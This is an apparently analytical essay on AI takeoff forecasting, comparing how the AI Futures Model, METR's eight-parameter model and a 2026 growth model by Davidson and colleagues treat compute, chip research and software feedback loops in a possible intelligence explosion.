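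Davidson's reply is weaker for gains in capability, as he acknowledges. Eth and Davidson give the example of researchers working on a GPT-12-sized model, who might learn little from GPT-3-sized experiments and need something closer to GPT-10. Better algorithms let a lab run more experiments of a given size, but they don't change the ratio of research compute to training compute in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Davidson is therefore most persuasive about achieving existing abilities with less compute, but his optimistic estimates of r rely heavily on new abilities.

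Eth and Davidson also suggest ways to learn more from the same chips. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, and AI researchers might extrapolate even further. They could remove bugs before an experiment starts, choose the most promising ideas and stop a run as soon as the result is clear. They could also focus on methods that need little compute, such as prompting and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps. With enough AI researchers, the field might move away from machine learning towards systems designed by hand.

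These methods could greatly speed up research without removing the bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's equation for frontier experiments, a large but constant x does not affect whether an explosion occurs. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that x kept rising. The GPT-4 example shows that x can be high, but gives no evidence that it can rise indefinitely. Davidson himself wrote in 2023 that he wouldn't be surprised if a shortage of experiments stopped an explosion after a couple of orders of magnitude.

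Experiments on the research process could narrow the disagreement. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, testing how algorithmic gains change with scale, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Randomized budgets would avoid a problem in the historical record, where compute and staff grew together, making their effects hard to separate.

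### Evidence from 2026

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions another assumption of the simple model, one that implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading scientist. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Improving only efficiency leaves research held back by the tasks that people still have to do, while improving only capability spreads the fixed stock of chips over more tasks, so AI does less on each. An explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1.

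Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by the fall in the computation needed to run AI at a fixed score on a science test, and combines this with three estimates based on training. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year on average and research staff about 2.4-fold, so r is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. He measures capability by the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. He attributes 46% of the growth in task length to software and estimates returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

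An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he says this shouldn't be read as its probability because the inputs are too uncertain. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else combined.

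His model includes the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out those needed for experiments and training. The 49% figure therefore applies only if experiments don't slow research down. If they do, an r of 1.07 leaves almost no margin above the threshold of 1.

AI companies report that AI already speeds up their own research, but Tadepalli points out that each publishes different statistics, which may not be the ones that matter most for forecasting an explosion. He cites a catalogue by Favaro and Wright that sorts Anthropic's model research into 378 kinds of task and rates how far AI has automated each. These ratings would measure capability more directly than task length does, but Favaro and Wright published only overall shares, so he could not use them. The companies' reports are also not a test of the fixed-chip thought experiment, because the companies are still adding chips.

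### Fixed chips and fixed efficiency

A fixed stock of chips is an assumption about how many chips a developer has, while physics limits only how efficient each chip can be. If FLOP/J and FLOP/$ stopped improving, developers could still buy more chips, and researchers could still run more experiments every year.

The difference is large at current growth rates, because most of the growth in physical compute comes from higher spending. The table shows what the growth equations imply for software once AI does all the research and the growth rate has stabilized. It uses r = 0.96 and a weight of two-thirds on compute when σ is 1. It also assumes that compute for experiments and for running AI grows as fast as training compute now does.

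| OOMs per year | Chips keep improving | Efficiency fixed, spending still rises | Stock of chips fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Software, σ below 1 | 0.68 | 0.52 | falls towards 0 |
| Software, σ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | falls towards 0 |

In both cases, a limit on chip efficiency slows software progress by about a quarter, while a fixed stock of chips eventually stops it. The slowdown would be greater if AI would otherwise have made chips improve faster, or once developers could no longer increase their spending. If σ and r are both above 1, software progress accelerates in all three columns until it approaches its own limits.

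Davidson and colleagues' estimates also show how restrictive the fixed stock is. They put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% with the software feedback loop alone, 75% when the chip technology loop is added and 90% when chip production is added too. A physical limit on efficiency would eventually end the contribution from chip technology but not from chip production, which they think has an 80% chance of accelerating by itself.

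## The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model: compute as an outside forecast

The strictest way to exclude AI's effect on hardware from a takeoff model is to fix the stock of chips. The AI Futures Model and a much smaller model from METR take a looser approach, in which computing power grows along a path the modeller chooses in advance. AI then has more compute every year, but nothing it does can change the supply.

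### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI would take over the work of AI research, and tracks five milestones. The same group wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace a leading developer's entire coding staff |
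| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Also match the best human researcher's judgment, so that the developer no longer needs human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Beat the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Beat the best people at those tasks by twice the gap between the best and the median professional |

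The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The original version estimates when that will happen by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete. In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", or skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The third stage starts with the Superhuman AI Researcher and continues until AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

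The same equations apply throughout:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort × (software efficiency)^(−β)

Throughput is a CES function of coding labor and experiment compute, with ρ at about −0.15, so the two are slight complements. The team's 90% range for the maximum research speedup from unlimited coding labor is 2x to about 200x. Taste has no such cap because it multiplies throughput. A researcher with twice the taste learns twice as much from the same experiments.

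Fast takeoffs in the model therefore usually depend on a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed faster than the last. If m is the number of times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles, the simple model's formula for doubling times applies with r = m/β. Lifland's median values in December 2025 were β = 0.315 and m = 0.248. These give an r of 0.79, so each doubling would take about 20% longer than the one before. Doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations.

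### Where the compute comes from

The AI Futures Model takes compute as a list of values for future years. It divides compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders, so all three grow at the same rate, which falls over time. AI Futures Project names chip production, investment and energy among the likely constraints on growth. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect slower growth in training compute to slow progress before AI automation speeds it up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* attributes the slowdown in compute growth to the time between starting a project and using it, which increases by about a year with each tenfold increase in scale. This would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

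The model has no variable for hardware efficiency, so within it AI cannot improve chips and there is no hardware ceiling. It does have an explicit ceiling on intelligence, but the team finds that this ceiling usually has little effect on the path to ASI.

The compute forecast still contains an assumption about chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, by the same team, projects that until the end of 2027 the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and chip efficiency will improve 1.35-fold a year. Better chips therefore supply a little over a third of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

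The compute forecast makes larger assumptions about the later years. METR approximates the AI Futures Model's path after 2030 with compute growth that starts at twofold a year and falls steadily to 1.25-fold by 2058. This allows for a considerable slowdown, since the final rate is lower than the current rate of chip improvement alone, but compute still grows by 5.8 OOMs over the 28 years. Better energy efficiency in CMOS chips could supply at most 2.7 of those, and the developer's electricity use would have to grow more than a thousandfold to supply the rest. A company using 10 gigawatts in 2030 would need over 12 terawatts by 2058, more than three times what the world generates today. The slowest simulations therefore rely on new chip technology or an enormous expansion of energy supply, neither of which appears in the equations.

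### Forecasts and what moves them

With Lifland's December parameters, AI goes from Automated Coder to ASI within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. The median is about five years. In the fastest runs, AI goes from Superhuman AI Researcher to ASI in months, while in others the intelligence explosion stops short of ASI, which then requires more compute.

Growing compute makes those failures less severe. The team's earlier takeoff model held compute fixed, so progress either accelerated or became very slow. The new model produces fewer very slow takeoffs because a developer whose software loop is too weak to accelerate still gets more chips every year.

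The forecasts have moved a lot since December:

- In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of dating the Automated Coder, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates. They also began to simulate training runs explicitly, which makes takeoff somewhat slower.
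- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The Automated Coder's arrival date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. According to METR, changing that one parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2049. The length of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and until recently there was almost no direct evidence about that rate.

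In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked 20 AI models and 24 human experts to design experiments for one of eight AI research tasks, with 40 hours of computing on a single H100. A separate AI did all the coding. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. This multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Putting the new trend into the AI Futures Model raises the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028.

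If that trend carried over to frontier research, chips would matter less, since doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the compute for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation, and there are good reasons for caution. Their tasks have quick, clean scores. The final quality of the models' results, regardless of compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. And none of the 540 submissions they classified by originality had a component that was new to the literature.

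### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, was too complex and too dependent on time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) describes his alternative, which took about 15 hours to build and write up. It has two equations:

rate of change of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

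f = 1 ÷ [1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v]

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of these tasks. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when f reaches 99%, each remaining task gets a hundred times as many people as it would without AI. Kwa assumes that these remaining tasks always limit how fast research goes.

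| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Software gain needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| Labor's share of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Difficulty of further software progress, β | 0.3–1 |
| Human researchers | double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
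| Compute | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold a year in 2030, falling to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

Kwa made several assumptions deliberately conservative. Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and the model does not include research taste as a separate factor that could drive a second phase of acceleration. The model therefore forecasts when AI takes over research, but not how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

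In the median simulation, AI automates more than 99% of AI research by late 2032 (mid-2032 elsewhere in the text). By 2035, in most simulations, software efficiency is 1,000 to 10 million times higher (up to 100 million elsewhere in the text) and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher. Kwa concludes that current trends would produce extremely powerful AI by the mid-2030s even without full automation.

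This result depends mostly on the outside compute forecast. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Compute grows roughly 140-fold between the start of 2026 and the start of 2032, which multiplies research output by 140^0.69, or about 30. Over the same period, the number of people per unautomated task grows about 660-fold if automation reaches 99%, but this multiplies output by only 660^0.21, or about 4. Kwa likewise writes that compute growth affects research output more than labor growth does.

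In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the date of 99% automation depends most on β and on how quickly efficiency gains turn into automation. But the analysis uses a single path for compute, so it doesn't show how a decade of slower chip progress would change that date. Kwa does give slower growth in compute and staff around 2030, together with a lack of new ideas, as an example of what could delay superhuman AI researchers past 2036.

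### A one-year takeoff and a ten-year takeoff

METR's compute path and the AI Futures Model's are about the same in 2030. If takeoff begins then, compute doubles in a one-year takeoff and grows about 500-fold (2.7 orders of magnitude) in a ten-year takeoff.

Suppose AI does chip research and triples the rate at which FLOP/$ improves, from the 0.13 OOMs a year in *Compute Forecast* to 0.39. New designs take a year to reach the market, which is Davidson's default. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that developers replace all their old chips at once, which exaggerates the benefit. The one-year takeoff ends before the first new chips arrive. In the ten-year takeoff, the new chips have nine years to improve, and the faster rate adds 2.3 OOMs.

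A hardware ceiling changes only the second case. The lower of the two CMOS ceilings derived from Davidson's model allows FLOP/$ to rise 2.7 OOMs above its late-2025 level. Under that ceiling, ordinary progress would use up 0.5 OOMs before 2030, and AI chip research would use up the remaining 2.2 in a little over six years.

| Growth in compute | One-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
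| Outside forecast | 2-fold | 500-fold |
| With AI chip research, no ceiling | 2-fold | 110,000-fold |
| With AI chip research, CMOS ceiling | 2-fold | 4,000-fold |

Under the outside forecast, compute grows 4,000-fold by about 2044 and 110,000-fold by about 2052. Leaving out chip research therefore puts the compute forecast four to twelve years behind by the end of a ten-year takeoff, depending on the ceiling. For a one-year takeoff, neither chip research nor the ceiling matters. The tripling is only an illustration, and a smaller speedup would narrow the gap.

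A model built around a shorter takeoff provides a check on the years in between. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that getting from Automated Coder to TED-AI at full speed would take 1.5 years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same estimate and treats compute as an outside trend that doubles every six months. In its equations, research with the same compute is ten times as productive at the end of takeoff as at the start, while quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

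Solving those equations with compute frozen gives a takeoff of about 32 months. If only chip efficiency stops improving, so that compute grows 3-fold a year instead of 4-fold, takeoff lasts about 20 months, two months longer than if chips kept improving. Extending the 4-fold trend over ten years would be absurd, because doubling every six months would multiply compute by a million.

Compute growth matters much more if AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress depends only on compute, which makes the growth rate of the time horizon proportional to the growth rate of compute. They use OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, this slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability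 from 2029 to 2033, and delays AI that completes them with 80% reliability by seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out a software explosion. The delays therefore show how much the dispute over compute bottlenecks matters, but they can't help settle it. The forecast also assumes that FLOP/$ keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. If chips approached a ceiling before 2030, the delays would be longer.

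### Should compute be an outside forecast?

The usual defense of leaving compute out of the feedback loop is that takeoff would be too fast for it to matter. Tadepalli, who holds compute fixed, explains in a footnote that compute is unlikely to join the loop on the short timescales that people worry about in a software explosion. The November forecasts strengthen this argument. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the first year of takeoff will run on chips that manufacturers have already designed and developers have largely ordered.

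The AI Futures Project accepts that the omission matters for longer takeoffs. Its December documentation says the model underestimates the probability of takeoffs under ten years because it leaves out automated chip research, automated chip production and the wider economy. Lifland thinks even a year might be enough for these to make a substantial difference. Partly for this reason, he puts the probability of reaching ASI within three years of the Automated Coder at 60%, compared with the model's 43%. His adjustment for takeoffs under one year is much smaller, from 26% to 30%.

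In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead writes that accounting for automated hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". He therefore caps the length of the takeoff to TED-AI in each simulation. The cap is equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or absent, so at least half of his simulated takeoffs last no more than five years.

This correction goes in the right direction, but the cap assumes that hardware growth can always make up for a stalled software loop in time. Chip research alone may not be enough. In the ten-year example, a CMOS ceiling cut the contribution from chip research from 2.3 OOMs to 0.9, and the rest would have to come from robots building more factories and power stations. A model with explicit chip loops could estimate how often hardware would compensate in time, whereas a random cap gives the same result wherever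 the ceiling is.

In the AI Futures Model, an early Automated Coder tends to be associated with a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo, however, suspects that a late one could lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because huge amounts of compute would have accumulated by then and the first successful methods would probably use it inefficiently. This is a hardware overhang, meaning existing compute that a new AI method can use as soon as it arrives. The overhang would make the starting level of compute more important than its later growth.

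Someone also has to revise an outside forecast by hand when investment in chips changes. Kwa points out that his model and the AI Futures Model, unlike GATE, don't follow AI's effects on the wider economy. By August 2026, nobody had updated the AI Futures Model's compute path since December, although Halstead had come to expect more investment than it assumed.

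## A 2026 growth model that links chip research and software research

The AI Futures Model and METR's model both leave out AI's effect on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, builds a growth model that includes it. In the model, progress in one field of research speeds up research in the others, and the extra output pays for more research. The paper derives the condition under which growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

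### From one research sector to a network

The model is semi-endogenous, like Davidson's earlier one. In a single field of research that AI has fully automated, progress accelerates if r exceeds 1. If AI does only a fraction f of the research tasks, doubling the number of AI workers multiplies the research input by 2^f, and the condition becomes r × f > 1.

Software and hardware affect each other through the size of the AI workforce, which grows in proportion to effective compute. An improvement in either technology enlarges the workforce, which can then do more research on both. In a simplified version of the model, with fixed spending and no need for experiments or lab equipment, progress accelerates when

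r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H > 1

Here r_S and r_H are the returns to research in software and hardware, and f_S and f_H are the shares of research tasks that AI does in each.

Suppose AI does 70% of software research, where r is 1, and 10% of chip research, where r is 4.5. The software term is 0.7 and the hardware term is 0.45. Both are below 1, so neither loop accelerates alone, but the terms sum to 1.15, so the two loops accelerate together. Now suppose the AI workforce grows by 10% for some outside reason. In the software loop, this adds 7% to the research input, which eventually makes software 7% more efficient. That enlarges the workforce by another 7%, which makes software a further 4.9% more efficient, and so on.

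| Growth of the AI workforce | Initial rise | 1st round | 2nd round | 3rd round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software loop only | 10% | 7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 33% |
| Chip technology loop only | 10% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 18% |
| Both loops | 10% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 15.2% | no limit |

With one loop, each round adds less than the one before and the total settles down. With both, each round adds more.

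The same reasoning extends to any number of technologies. A square table can show how much a 1% gain in each technology eventually adds to itself and to every other technology. Growth is explosive if the table's largest eigenvalue, a measure of how much one trip around the network amplifies a gain, exceeds 1. Growth can therefore be explosive even if no technology directly improves itself. For example, if a 1% gain in software added 2% to chips, and a 1% gain in chips added 0.6% to software, a 1% gain in software would lead, through better chips, to another 1.2% gain in software.

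Economic growth adds another loop, because higher output pays for more chips. If spending on chips rises in line with output, the condition becomes

r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H + (r_A ÷ s) × f_A + f_Y > 1

r_A is the returns to research in the rest of the economy and f_A is the share of that research AI does. f_Y is the share of the work of producing goods and services that AI does, and s is labor's share of national income. Dividing by s accounts for ordinary investment, since a more productive economy also builds more machines and buildings, which raise output again.

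### How much automation it takes

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that whether growth is explosive depends on labor's share of income today, the returns to research in each technology, and the share of tasks automated in each sector. They take their estimates of these returns from two earlier studies. One measures how much research it takes to sustain progress in various industries, and the other finds that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year.

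Phillips and Korinek (2026) give a simple benchmark for chips in *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast episode with one of the paper's authors. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years has required about 8% more researchers each year. In continuous terms, the technology grows 35% a year while research grows 7.7%, so r is about 4.5, a little below the 5.2 that Davidson used in 2023.

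If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold for explosive growth in this column is only 13%. The simplified condition gives nearly the same answer. With r_S = 1, r_H = 4.5, r_A = 0.3 and s = 0.6, the four terms add up to 7 times the automated share, and chips account for 4.5 of the 7. The total exceeds 1 once AI does about 14% of tasks.

Below the threshold, automation raises the long-run growth rate without making it explosive. The column reports that growth doubles when AI does 8% of tasks, and the simplified condition agrees:

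| Share of tasks automated in every sector | Long-run growth rate, as a multiple of the rate without AI |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 |
| 8% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 3.0 |
| 12% | 5.5 |
| 14.3% | no limit |

Davidson and colleagues find that automating chip research does the most to bring on explosive growth. Automating a task there has about ten times the effect of automating a task in the production of goods and services. The simplified condition gives a ratio of only 4.5, so it reproduces the ranking but understates the gap.

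These thresholds look low partly because the model assumes that enough progress on automated tasks can make up for slow progress on the rest. Critics dispute this assumption.

### A slow start, then six years to infinity

Davidson and colleagues say that when the feedback is only just strong enough to cross the threshold, output may still take many decades to reach a singularity, the point at which it becomes infinite. In their illustrative calibration, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

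A small simulation of such a path includes only the software and chip loops, with r_S = 1 and r_H = 4.5. AI does all software research and 5% of chip research. At the start, software efficiency triples every year and FLOP/$ doubles every two years. Spending on chips grows by 3% a year, far more slowly than it does now. New chips replace old ones immediately.

| Year | Software progress, OOMs per year | Total software gain, OOMs | Total gain in FLOP/$, OOMs |
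|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 1.1 |

Both technologies reach infinity shortly after the end of year six, close to the published result. The first two years would look like little more than strong software progress. Chips contribute few orders of magnitude directly, but they make software progress accelerate, when r_S = 1 alone would keep it steady.

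The timing is very sensitive to the returns in software. If r_S is 0.8 instead of 1, the two terms still add up to slightly more than 1, so growth is explosive, but the same simulation takes more than thirty years to reach infinity. Tadepalli's range for r_S is wide enough to include both values.

Proving that equations like these reach infinity in finite time can be difficult. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Charles Jones (2026) reports that one such proof in a well-known 2019 paper he co-wrote had an error. The economist Phil Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro later produced a more elegant one.

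### What the result means without a physical limit

Output can become infinite in this model because the model includes no physical limit. Returns to chip research stay the same however good chips get, whereas in Davidson's earlier model they fall to zero when chips reach a ceiling. Davidson and colleagues say their result is about what is possible, and they list physical constraints on building compute among the factors that will shape what actually happens.

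The condition can therefore show only whether progress speeds up or slows down from a given starting point, while returns stay near their current values. How far any acceleration goes depends on limits that the modeler has to add, so the infinity is not a forecast.

Suppose returns to chip research drop to zero once FLOP/$ has risen by 2.7 OOMs, the lower CMOS ceiling derived earlier. In the six-year simulation, this makes no difference for more than five years. Software would reach its limit first, passing 12 OOMs (roughly Forethought's estimate of how far it can improve) after about 5.3 years, when chips had improved by only 1.2 OOMs. Even if chips stopped improving after a single OOM, this would be delayed by only about two months, because software would already be gaining more than 5 OOMs a year. With GATE's more cautious limit of 4 OOMs, software would reach its limit in less than four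 years.

The result reverses when r_S is 0.8. Chips reach the 2.7-OOM ceiling after about eleven years, long before the explosion, and progress then slows because r_S is below the threshold.

Chips matter even more if AI automates every sector equally, since they supply most of the feedback. Without chip progress, the threshold in the simplified condition rises from 14% of tasks to 40%. If the returns instead decline in a straight line, as in Davidson's earlier model, acceleration ends well before the ceiling:

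| Share of tasks automated in every sector | Acceleration ends when r_H falls to | Chip gain by then, with 2.7 OOMs of headroom | Chip gain by then, with 6 OOMs of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.2 | 0.2 OOMs | 0.4 OOMs |
| 20% | 2.5 | 1.2 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs |
| 30% | 0.8 | 2.2 OOMs | 4.9 OOMs |
| 40% | 0 | 2.7 OOMs | 6 OOMs |

At the historical rate of one doubling every two years, chips gain 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. An economy with 20% automation and a CMOS ceiling would have at most about eight years of acceleration, and fewer if AI sped up chip research. At 15% automation, it would have little more than a year. The published 13% threshold is therefore a poor guide to whether the world could get close to a singularity, since an economy just past the threshold needs decades of undiminished returns to chip research. However, AI could keep taking over more tasks, which would strengthen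 the other terms as the hardware term weakened.

The 6 OOMs in the table come from Forethought's Landauer estimate. Using them for FLOP/$ assumes that chips and electricity get cheaper at the same rate.

### Weak links

Economists' main objection is about the tasks that AI can't do. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat every task as essential, so total output stays finite even if output on some tasks is infinite. They call the slow tasks "weak links". In the growth model linking chip and software research, a large enough AI workforce can make up for any weak link except where AI does nothing.

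With weak links, the f in the condition becomes the percentage by which output rises when the AI workforce grows by 1%, rather than a count of tasks. That percentage shrinks as AI labor becomes abundant. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and agree that such bottlenecks are important, but they reply that AI can also take over new tasks, and that fast enough automation offsets the dampening.

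AI has to take on new tasks quickly to keep f from falling as its workforce grows. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI starts out doing 20% of them. If the AI workforce grows tenfold and takes on no new tasks, f falls from 0.20 to 0.02, and the feedback nearly vanishes. To keep f at 0.20, AI must be doing 44% of tasks by then, 71% after a second tenfold increase, and 89% after a third. That pace is demanding when the workforce grows tenfold or more a year, and it probably applies to chip research more than to software, because chip research depends on physical experiments.

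Dampening also weakens the six-year scenario. AI does all of the software research in that scenario, so software has no weak links. But AI does only 5% of chip research, and a tenfold larger workforce would cut f for chips to about 0.005 unless AI took on more of the work. Chips would then improve at roughly their ordinary pace. With r_S at exactly 1, that pace would still speed up software progress, but only exponentially, so software progress would never reach infinity in finite time.

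Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy resemble the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. Growth accelerates in both simulations because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but it becomes explosive only when the last weak links disappear.

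Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence partly supports the reply about new tasks. They calculate that 87% of productivity growth in US private business since 1950 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but taken over no more tasks. This makes the pace of automation the central question, as Davidson and colleagues argue. The weakest evidence is the measure of which tasks machines took over each year, which came from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research. Jones and Tonetti call this measure "heroic" and warn in their draft that the numbers may change.

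*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two sides to how seriously they take weak links. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field of research: the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The explosion condition in the 2026 model uses only the task share, so it is easy to calculate but leaves out much of what economists dispute.

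Daron Acemoglu used a different method and reached a much lower estimate, that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. He multiplied the share of jobs affected, the share of their tasks AI could do and the gain per task. In the podcast, Korinek calls this a reasonable description of the AI of 2024, but says it ignores later improvements and AI's contribution to its own development.

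### Can a million times as many researchers work in parallel?

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that even if AI did every task, more researchers would help only if they could divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Twice as many factories can always make twice as many goods by duplicating existing production, but a research team that duplicates another's work produces a mostly worthless copy of the same discovery. Trammell says models of technological progress lack a parameter for researchers' ability to divide, coordinate and combine their work.

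As in Davidson's earlier model, a constant rate of duplication would not change the explosion condition. But the returns to chip research were measured while the workforce grew by about 8% a year, whereas in the six-year simulation the AI workforce grows about a million-fold in four years. If coordination gets harder as research teams grow, those returns could greatly overstate how quickly AI would improve chips, even if chips were still far from their physical limits.

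## Slowing Moore's law and the chance of a fast takeoff

Chip progress might slow down because large research teams are hard to coordinate, because silicon is nearing its physical limits, or because governments hold the industry back. Some skeptics conclude that a fast takeoff is unlikely. Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, expects Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to end within a few years. He is writing about economic growth. Applied to AI takeoff, his argument has three premises:

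1. Chips will improve much more slowly than they have in the past.
2. Software progress largely follows hardware progress, so it will slow down too.
3. A fast takeoff requires rapid growth in effective compute.

Conclusion: a fast takeoff is less likely than past progress would suggest.

Vinding uses the second premise to answer people who say that the real growth in information technology is in software. If they are right, chip progress could stall without slowing AI much.

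Slower chip progress could delay takeoff and slow the growth of effective compute during it. Takeoff would also start with less physical computing power, and developers would already have used up more of the possible software improvements.

### Slower growth during takeoff

In 2023, Davidson expected software efficiency to grow by 31% a year, spending on chips by 22% and FLOP/$ by 23%, before counting any help from AI. These are continuous rates, so they add up to 76%, and dividing by the natural logarithm of 10 gives 0.33 OOMs a year. His best guess is that takeoff covers 4 OOMs, but developers could gain one of these by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run, which would leave 3.

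| Assumption | Software | Spending | FLOP/$ | OOMs per year | Years for 3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips keep improving | 31% | 22% | 23% | 0.33 | 9 |
| Chips improve half as fast | 31% | 22% | 11.5% | 0.28 | 11 |
| Chips stop improving | 31% | 22% | 0% | 0.23 | 13 |
| Chips stop improving and software slows too | 15% | 22% | 0% | 0.16 | 19 |

The last row adds Vinding's second premise in its simplest form. Growth in physical compute falls from 45% to 22% a year, and software progress falls in the same proportion. This lengthens the delay from four years to ten.

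Davidson's own total is slightly higher, about 0.4 OOMs a year, because he expects FLOP/$ to grow faster as research budgets grow. At that rate 3 OOMs take about eight years, so stopping chip progress would add five years rather than four. The illustration also leaves out AI's contribution to research, which would shorten the time in every row.

The delay is much smaller at the recent rate of one OOM a year, because developers now get most of their additional compute by spending more. Without better chips, 3 OOMs would take 3.6 years instead of 3, or 3.9 if software progress slows in proportion to growth in physical compute.

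### A later start

To see how slower improvement in chips affects the period before takeoff, we can assume that takeoff begins when effective compute is four orders of magnitude above today's level, and that 2023 growth rates apply until then.

| At the start of takeoff | Chips keep improving | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| Years from now | 12 | 17 |
| Gain from software | 1.6 OOMs | 2.3 OOMs |
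| Gain from spending | 1.2 OOMs | 1.7 OOMs |
| Gain from FLOP/$ | 1.2 OOMs | 0 |

Effective compute is the same in both columns. If better software helps to run AI as much as it helps to train it, developers can also run the same number of AI researchers. But if chips stop improving, those researchers have only a fifth as much physical compute for their experiments. That would slow them down if experiments still need as much physical compute after algorithms improve.

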